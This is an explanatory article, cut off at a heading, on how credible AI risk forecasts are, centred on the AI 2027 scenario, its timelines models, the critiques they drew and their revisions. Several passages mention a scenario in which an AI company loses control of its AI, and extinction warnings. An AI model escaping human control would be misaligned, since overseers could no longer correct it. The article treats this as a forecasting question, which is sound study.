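# Credibility of AI risk forecasts and how governments respond to repeated warnings

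## What counts as a forecast, a warning and a false alarm

Forecasts of AI risk are predictions about how fast artificial intelligence will improve and what harm it may do. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and campaigners all make them. Some forecasts are a single number, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. Others are long stories with dated events. A well-known example, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes month by month how an AI company might automate its own research and, in one of two endings, lose control of the resulting AI.

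Governments have to decide what to do about such predictions before anyone can know whether they are right. The argument over them intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), quit over fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Several prominent researchers backed the warning. Critics answered that the industry had been raising false alarms for years. Whether they have a point depends partly on how earlier predictions turned out and partly on what they mean by "forecast", "warning" and "false alarm", terms that people use loosely.

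### Forecasts, warnings and calls for policy

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. For example, someone might predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, will exist by 2030.

A harm warning is a statement that AI may cause a particular kind of damage. It often includes neither a date nor a probability. For example, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

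A call for policy is a claim about what somebody should do, for instance that governments should license the largest AI projects.

Capability forecasts, harm warnings and calls for policy need different evidence. Anyone can check a capability forecast by waiting for the date and testing the systems. A harm warning also needs an argument that the capability will lead to damage, and that argument can be wrong even if the capability arrives on schedule. A call for policy needs some estimate of whether the policy would work and what its downsides would be. Someone can consistently expect AGI by 2030 and think it will go fine, or fear it while not expecting it until 2060. Someone can also take the extinction risk seriously and still oppose a pause, because they think less careful developers would use the time to catch up.

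*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) draws similar distinctions. It treats a warning as a variable mix of knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims, which roughly cover what is going on, why the listener should care and what to do about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to keep action claims out of their scenario, calling it "not a recommendation or exhortation".

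Public debate often confuses these kinds of claim. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who work in AI are poor guides because most of their predictions have been wrong. Missed dates are a good reason to doubt the next predicted date, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would be safe once built.

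*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, groups together an even wider range of claims. It lists extinction warnings and forecasts of job losses alongside Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars. Jones's separate and better complaint is that reporters repeat the alarming numbers without asking how the harm would come about. That is the right question to ask about a harm warning, and someone's past predictions about spam don't help answer it.

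The psychologist Gary Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative, and some was outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus added that the media too rarely distinguish between these.

### Scenarios, modes and medians

Climate scientists settled some of this vocabulary long ago. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, written for the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a projection as any description of the future and the path leading to it. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, not a forecast. A later IPCC glossary, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, makes the same distinction. The earlier text adds that if people can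 assign probabilities to a range of scenarios, the field arguably needs a new term for something between a scenario and a forecast.

*AI 2027* falls in that gap because it presents one of many possible futures but also calls it a best guess and states predictive accuracy as its goal. A reasonable name for this kind of work is "scenario forecast", meaning a dated, step-by-step story of how events might unfold, presented as one plausible course and often backed by a quantitative model.

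A forecast written as a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but it gives other people something definite to dispute. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described this tradeoff on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The writers had to choose specific goals for their fictional AIs, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

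Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Lifland gave the example of a world where something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome for every month will write a story with no strange events, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

Dates raise a similar difficulty. A careful forecaster doesn't hold that AGI will arrive in a given year. They spread their confidence over many years, and the result is a probability distribution, which people in this field call a timeline. Here is an invented one, from the start of 2026:

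| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, and it falls in 2030, the year the running total passes 50%. The median is later because AGI can't arrive much before 2027 but can arrive decades after. Although 2027 is this forecaster's most likely year, they also think there's a 76% chance that it will end without AGI.

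A reporter who compares the mode in this table with the median will find a three-year delay, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Something like this happened to *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2027 was the mode, while at publication Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031; several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians.

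### The four outcomes of a warning

Weather services sort their warnings with a two-by-two table. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of tornado alerts, reproduce the version that the US weather agency NOAA uses. With the labels changed to suit other dangers, it looks like this:

| | The harm comes | The harm does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
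| **Nobody warned** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm, then, is a warning after which the harm did not come, though nobody did anything to prevent it. A miss is a harm that came without adequate warning. (The word also covers an advance in AI that forecasters failed to see coming.)

False alarms and missed events can both be common at once. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters give no warning for roughly three in ten confirmed tornadoes. With the same instruments, it's hard to reduce one error without increasing the other. Lim and colleagues note that US forecasters have put more weight on avoiding false alarms since 2012. The false alarm ratio then fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected in advance.

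Even for tornadoes, people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Under the official rules, a warning is also a false alarm if the tornado touches down at a different place or time from the one predicted. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 Americans in which some respondents called such cases near misses, and others thought a false alarm meant a siren set off by accident.

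The timing rule matters a good deal for AI. If a forecaster expects a dangerous capability in 2027 and it appears in 2029, that is a false alarm followed by a miss under the tornado standard. But it would have been a fairly good warning for a government that needed several years to prepare.

A tornado warning covers a named area and a set period, so once the period ends, anyone can check whether it was a hit or a false alarm. A warning of danger "in the very near term" has no end date, so sceptics can call it false after six months while believers still call it pending after six years, with no agreed rule to settle the disagreement.

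### Cases outside the table

Some warnings don't fit any of the four boxes, and a lot of the quarrel about AI concerns these.

When a warning leads to successful prevention, it looks like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that whoever issues a warning presumes bad outcomes if people ignore it. The warning is therefore conditional, and if people act and no harm follows, that is what the person who gave the warning would have predicted. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and by 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh was treating the lack of talk about ozone as a sign that there had never been much to worry about. People still argue over the year 2000 computer problem for the same reason.

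The paradox is also a convenient excuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. People who make this claim should be able to name who acted and explain how the action could have stopped the harm. Their case is much stronger if they can point to a comparison, such as a country or company that did nothing and was harmed as a result.

Some warnings have deadlines that haven't passed yet. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% over roughly the next ten years. Writing in October 2026, only weeks later, Jones reviewed this warning and older ones and concluded that "None of that has come to pass." A few weeks without catastrophe were to be expected whether Hubinger is right or wrong. Even a full year without one would lower the risk only slightly, to about 9.1% for the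 remaining nine years if the original 10% is spread evenly over the decade.

The hardest warnings to classify are those that gave the event a low probability. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a meteorology paper, reworks Aesop's fable as a calculation. Let *C* be what it costs the villagers to run up the hill, *L* what they lose if a wolf reaches an undefended flock, and *p* the probability that a wolf is there. Staying put costs them *pL* on average and responding costs *C*, so the boy should shout whenever *p* is greater than *C/L*. If six villagers each give up an hour worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, *C* is $60, *L* is $600, and the threshold is 10%. When the chance of a wolf is just over 10%, shouting is the correct decision, yet nearly nine in ten such shouts will bring the villagers out for nothing. Roulston and Smith add that even perfect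 probability forecasts would produce these "false" alarms, so nobody can judge a forecast from a single one.

People who give low-probability warnings can be judged on their record, but only over many warnings. Suppose an alarmed person puts the chance of some harm at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If the harm doesn't come, an onlooker who began undecided should favour the sceptic by only about 52 to 48, because the sceptic had given that outcome 99% and the alarmed person had given it 90%. After fifty separate warnings of this kind, all without harm, the odds in the sceptic's favour are over a hundred to one.

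There are too few separate forecasts of human extinction to judge forecasters by. Fifty people repeating the same ten-year warning have made only one forecast, and if it came true nobody would be alive to score it. Any track record has to come from the same people's predictions about AI capabilities and smaller harms. Their record on capabilities is therefore relevant to their warnings of harm, but only as evidence of their judgement.

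### Two ways of crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, the boy knows there is no wolf and shouts for fun, and the Greek moral is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now often use "crying wolf" to describe being openly alarmed about something that turned out well. The phrase still implies dishonesty, so it can make someone who honestly warned of a 10% chance of harm sound like a liar.

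Both uses appear in the AI debate. Hendershott (2026) keeps the original sense in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, where the concern is leaders who constantly lie to their people until the people can no longer tell truth from falsehood. Jones mixes the two, accusing companies of bad faith for "criti-hype" (playing up the dangers of their products to advertise their power) and listing predicted events that never happened as evidence of bad forecasting.

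Showing that someone lied, as the boy who cried wolf did, takes different evidence from showing that they forecast badly. To show that someone lied, a critic needs evidence of what that person believed at the time, and the fact that the predicted event never happened doesn't provide it. To show that someone forecast badly, a critic needs a set of their predictions and a test of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of all the things a person called 10% likely, about one in ten should have occurred. Many sincere people would fail that test, so others may have good reason to discount an honest forecaster's probabilities.

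### From forecast to decision

Several steps separate a forecast from a government's decision. Other people judge whether the forecast's reasoning was sound and, later, whether events bore it out. Officials and the public believe or doubt it, and the government acts or does not. A warning can get through one step and stop at the next. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes warnings that officials ignore from those they disbelieve and those they simply don't act on. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) found that many outside experts and intelligence analysts are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and don't press anyone to accept their advice or give it priority.

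Whether ministers act on a warning can also depend on more than whether they believe it. They may fully accept a warning but do nothing because something else seems more urgent. They may also act on one they half doubt because the precaution costs little, as with the villagers and their $60.

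## How scenario forecasts of AI are made

Forecasters usually start from past cases, as an insurer does when it counts old house fires. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past cases to count. AI forecasters instead use expert opinion and trends in measurable things such as computing power and test results. A scenario forecast like *AI 2027* uses both and adds a story of how events might unfold.

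### Asking people

The simplest method is to survey experts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review this and other methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. In the largest surveys, AI researchers estimate when a milestone will arrive, and the organisers report the median answer. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the median date was 2060.

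The answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for AI that is better than people at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Even if employers need some years to adopt the machines, it's hard to see why the second should come 69 years after the first. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and made one up to suit the question.

Forecasting panels and websites collect predictions from people who forecast repeatedly and can see how accurate they were. On the website Metaculus, thousands of users enter probabilities and revise them as news arrives, and the site combines them into one forecast. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Because a forecast can be scored only if someone can tell whether the event has happened, Metaculus defines AGI as passing a list of specific tests. Passing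 them is easier than doing everything people mean by "AGI", and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the site's dates earlier than those from surveys. They also warn that people who forecast the next few months well may not be good at forecasting an unprecedented event.

### Extending trends

Other forecasters start from computing power. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, used that to estimate how much computing power developers might need to train an equally capable AI, and projected when they could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Later analysts put newer figures for spending and efficiency into similar models and got dates around 2030.

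The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power, which varies by orders of magnitude. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, if two forecasters' brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, their predicted dates differ by a little over four years. If budgets run out and growth slows to a doubling every two years, the dates differ by twenty years. A later model, by Tom Davidson in 2023, adds a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI, as do the forecasts behind *AI 2027*.

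Trend extrapolation extends a line through past results, without any comparison to the brain. The most important trend for *AI 2027* comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and records which ones an AI completes. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the AI succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

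Forecasters can extend METR's trend line without a theory of intelligence, but they have to assume that the trend will continue and that METR's tasks resemble real work. Most of those tasks have clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, and much of the work engineers do at an AI company has neither.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

The writers developed the scenario in *AI 2027* one period at a time, rather than turning a model's output into a story. By their account, they began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped it all and started again. After finishing the ending in which the AI companies race ahead, they went back and wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. That branch also took several attempts.

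The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, to explore how governments and companies might react to advances in AI. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI coder and China has stolen a copy. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

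According to its front page, the scenario drew on about 25 of these games. They can turn up reactions that a single writer would miss, but they are weak evidence about what will happen because the players all start from the writers' premises. The designers chose April 2027 as the starting point because they saw it as the last moment in their story that was anywhere close to "a robust prediction". So they had much less confidence in the later events, including the loss of control that made the scenario famous.

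More than 100 people commented on drafts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, who is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

The team published five research supplements with the story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI takes over coding, the goals of future AIs, and security. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". Kokotajlo later explained that the team had written the supplements and the story in parallel, though many readers had assumed that the story came from the supplements. The team used the computing figures directly in the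 scenario, and its early work on AI goals determined the goals of the fictional AIs. The timelines model mostly served as a check. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2027 when the project began, and the modelling helped push it to 2028. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of the implications. They would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

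Lifland estimated that the team spent about 5% as much effort on the timelines model as on the scenario. The team also sent reviewers the timelines supplement, but Lifland thought almost none of them had looked at it. The long list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the dates were sound.

Kokotajlo disputes that his forecast is science fiction. He told Jasmine Sun in an interview that people mostly write fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen. That purpose doesn't make his prediction any more accurate, so the numbers behind it still matter.

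### The calculations behind the 2027 date

The supplement *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler method extends METR's time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with an AI that could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The forecasters then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half of working time. Lifland, who thought real work was much harder than METR's tests, had a middle estimate of ten years. From 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's estimate and about 16 to reach Lifland's.

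Lifland and Jurkovic also had to decide how quickly the doublings would come. METR's long-run figure was seven months, but the pace had been faster since 2024, and they settled on 4.5 months. They thought the doubling time might also shrink, because going from a one-month project to a two-month project may require fewer new skills than going from a one-day task to a two-day task. Lifland gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" (faster than exponential) growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

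The table shows how many months each assumption gives, counting from March 2025 and leaving out every other part of the model.

| Assumed growth | Months to Jurkovic's target | Months to Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 70 | 114 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 29 | 37 |

The bottom row has a strange property. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. With *T* as the length of the first doubling, the time for *n* doublings is

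*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds 10*T*. When *T* is 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. The AI's horizon therefore passes every finite length, including a thousand years, by December 2028. Under this assumption, the AI's starting capability and the difficulty of the target hardly matter.

Lifland preferred the second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a forecast of when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

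| Gap (median estimate, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

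These medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though the median of each total would be somewhat different. They disagreed most about feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI able to finish long projects with automatic tests would soon learn to manage without the tests, but FutureSearch doubted it. All three were guessing about systems that did not exist yet, and Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

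A computer then drew thousands of random values from ranges like these and recorded the arrival date each time. After the forecasters adjusted the results for things the model left out, their median dates were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz praised the other forecasters' work and explained why the FutureSearch team expected a later date.

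Both methods assume that AI will speed up AI research on the way to superhuman coders, but the code for this contained a mistake. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 today and by 8.5 once superhuman coders exist. The forecasters meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier, which made it 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved their model's median by about nine months.

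### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes on internet forums as "titotal" reviewed the timelines model and its code and published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. titotal pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date whatever the starting point, and cited a Reddit user who had reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive. The starting horizon has little effect in the formula above. With Lifland's ten-year target, cutting it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of sixty billion, delays arrival from 37 months to about 45.

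titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was still at a few months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had chosen the form of the curve fairly arbitrarily and should ideally have allowed for several forms. They still found titotal's alternative less plausible than their own. They said that somebody who rejected built-in superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

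A second complaint was that data played a smaller part than readers would think. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own date ranges, and Jurkovic's was centred well before the curve's. Lifland defended this by saying that forecasters should adjust trends by judgement when they know something the data doesn't show. The authors agreed that they should have explained it better, and that the model might be better without the RE-Bench step. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left out the forecasters' ranges.

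titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although Jurkovic had put the effect at 3% to 30%. The authors said at the time that they hadn't looked into this part of the critique. It seems to have been a symptom of the coding mistake they disclosed that December. In the formula they had intended, the multiplier can't fall below 1 however far back one runs it, so the speedup since 2022 could not have been more than about 10%.

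The team also published a graph of time horizons curving steeply upwards, which Alexander called AI 2027's prediction. titotal found that the timelines model hadn't generated it. One version also gave the latest AI a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AIs, which made the curve look like a better fit. The team conceded that the graph did not closely represent their model, apologised, and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other errors.

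The two sides never agreed on whether the model had been worth publishing. titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people promoting them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it had let critics like titotal find its mistakes.

titotal was right that the assumed curve did much of the work, as the first table shows: the same 15-minute starting point leads to anything from 29 to 114 months. The authors have a point too, because steady doubling is also an assumption, and a forecaster has to choose something. But steady doubling at least has six years of data behind it. Most of the case for the superexponential curve was an intuition about which tasks are hard.

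### The August 2026 model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the 2025 model, for reasons that overlap with titotal's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons: nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding would require, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons are growing superexponentially.

Their milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the useful part is the uplift minus 1. They assume that this part grows exponentially:

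*U* − 1 = (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *U*₀ is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift after *t* months, and *d* is the number of months in which the useful part doubles. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The useful part therefore starts at 1 and goes to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes the uplift 3, 5, 9 and 17 after 5, 10, 15 and 20 months. It reaches 20 slightly later. Solving for *t* gives the exact figure:

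*t* = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counted from mid-August 2026, that is May 2028. The result changes with the inputs:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |

The choice of target matters less, because the group's full model uses an uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder instead of 20, and that adds only three and a half months in this formula. This is an improvement on using time horizons, where Lifland's target was about 80 times Jurkovic's.

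The biggest remaining uncertainty is how large the uplift is today. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, though Lifland and colleagues suspect that such staff overestimate it. With a doubling time of 5 months, an Automated Coder would arrive in about a year if uplift is 4 today, or in almost four years if it is 1.04.

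The evidence on doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The formula subtracts 1 from each estimate before measuring growth, so the increase is from 0.25 to 3. That is twelvefold, or about three and a half doublings at two months each. Part of the increase came from Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model that arrived ahead of the long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the figure to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought the true pace was slower. Because of the subtraction, the staff's bias doesn't cancel out completely even if they exaggerate by the same factor every year.

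The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. It also combines uplift with two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive: the old time-horizon method, and the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capabilities. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates. The authors call this "somewhat encouraging", which is fair, since the agreement is weaker evidence when one person chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo did at least choose his inputs before calculating the results, whereas Lifland chose some of his after seeing the simple uplift model's results.

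Each author then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved the dates later because earlier versions had contained mistakes and this one might too. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. They ended up with these forecasts:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
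| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who share a model and talk regularly thus give median dates more than two years apart and 90% dates forty years apart. The dates also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast wouldn't be wrong if the Automated Coder came late because a government had slowed AI down.

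### Several futures, or one that the authors want

Other scenario writers describe several possible futures instead of one. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold or whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers.

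The researchers then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out any combination with an escalating race between the US and China but no automated AI research, which alone removed 128 of the 512. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with 20 outside experts, none recruited from AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20, so *AI 2027* and the CFG scenarios are not fully independent.

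CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. In the other, a late breakthrough leaks into freely available models, and criminals use them for a wave of cyberattacks.

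CFG decided against giving the scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about each one. Readers can't get probabilities by counting the endings either, because the researchers left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they did this because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because such futures are unlikely. The set is therefore useful for testing whether a policy would hold up in very different conditions, but a minister can't use it to judge which conditions to expect.

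A third kind of scenario describes what its writers would like to happen. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published one called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the world slows AI development and pauses it at about the level of top human experts. It resembles *AI 2027* in form, but it recommends a policy, so it won't be shown to be a bad plan just because the world takes another course.

### Why detail persuades

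Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

People often fail to notice that adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more likely. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave that scenario a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason. That can't be right, since a break that follows an invasion is still a break. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made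 it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* is open to the same error. It has far more than ten steps, and its supplements can add to the effect, because pages of research behind one step may make a reader feel surer of the whole chain. *AI 2027* defends the detail on the grounds that working through a complete story made its writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed.

The outcome people care about may be much more likely than the 11% chance of that exact story. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American company's AI, which intensifies the race. Without the theft, a Chinese company might catch up on its own, with much the same effect. Suppose that whenever one of the ten steps fails, there is a 50% chance that something else has the same effect. The chance that each step's effect occurs is then 90%, and the chance of reaching the end rises to 35%.

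Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps, gives each one a modest probability and ignores the other routes. For example, getting to work tomorrow looks unlikely if it depends on waking up on time, finding the keys and catching a particular bus, but someone who misses that bus can take the next one.

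## The AI 2027 forecast: how it was received and revised

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. By the end of that year, its authors expected the main events to come years later than in the scenario. By November 2026, they again expected them in 2027. They published each revision with their reasons, which makes the episode a good case for studying how a forecast gains and loses credibility.

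### The first readers

Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about an AI takeover without working through how it would happen, and that the team wrote the scenario to fill this gap. The team reported in a post about reactions to *AI 2027* that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Another 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

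In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

People took the scenario seriously partly because of who wrote it. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that described the spread of chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He also expected AI propaganda to work better than it has. Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI and resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's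 forecasting platform.

Kokotajlo's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right. His 2021 essay is better evidence of skill, though it is only one forecast. Lifland's ranking comes from many scored questions, most of them about events a few months away.

The team also invited sceptics to bet against the forecast. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than the 2021 essay. He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Neither bet settles before 2028.

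Many early critics thought the story moved too fast. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected a long delay between AIs that score highly on coding tests and AIs that code well at work. Steve Newman, a software engineer, criticized the later part of the story, in which AI compresses roughly a century of research into about a year. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job nobody can speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did 95% of research instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, research would go only 20 times as fast.

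The team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the job is left for slower humans. But Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit.

### The dates move back

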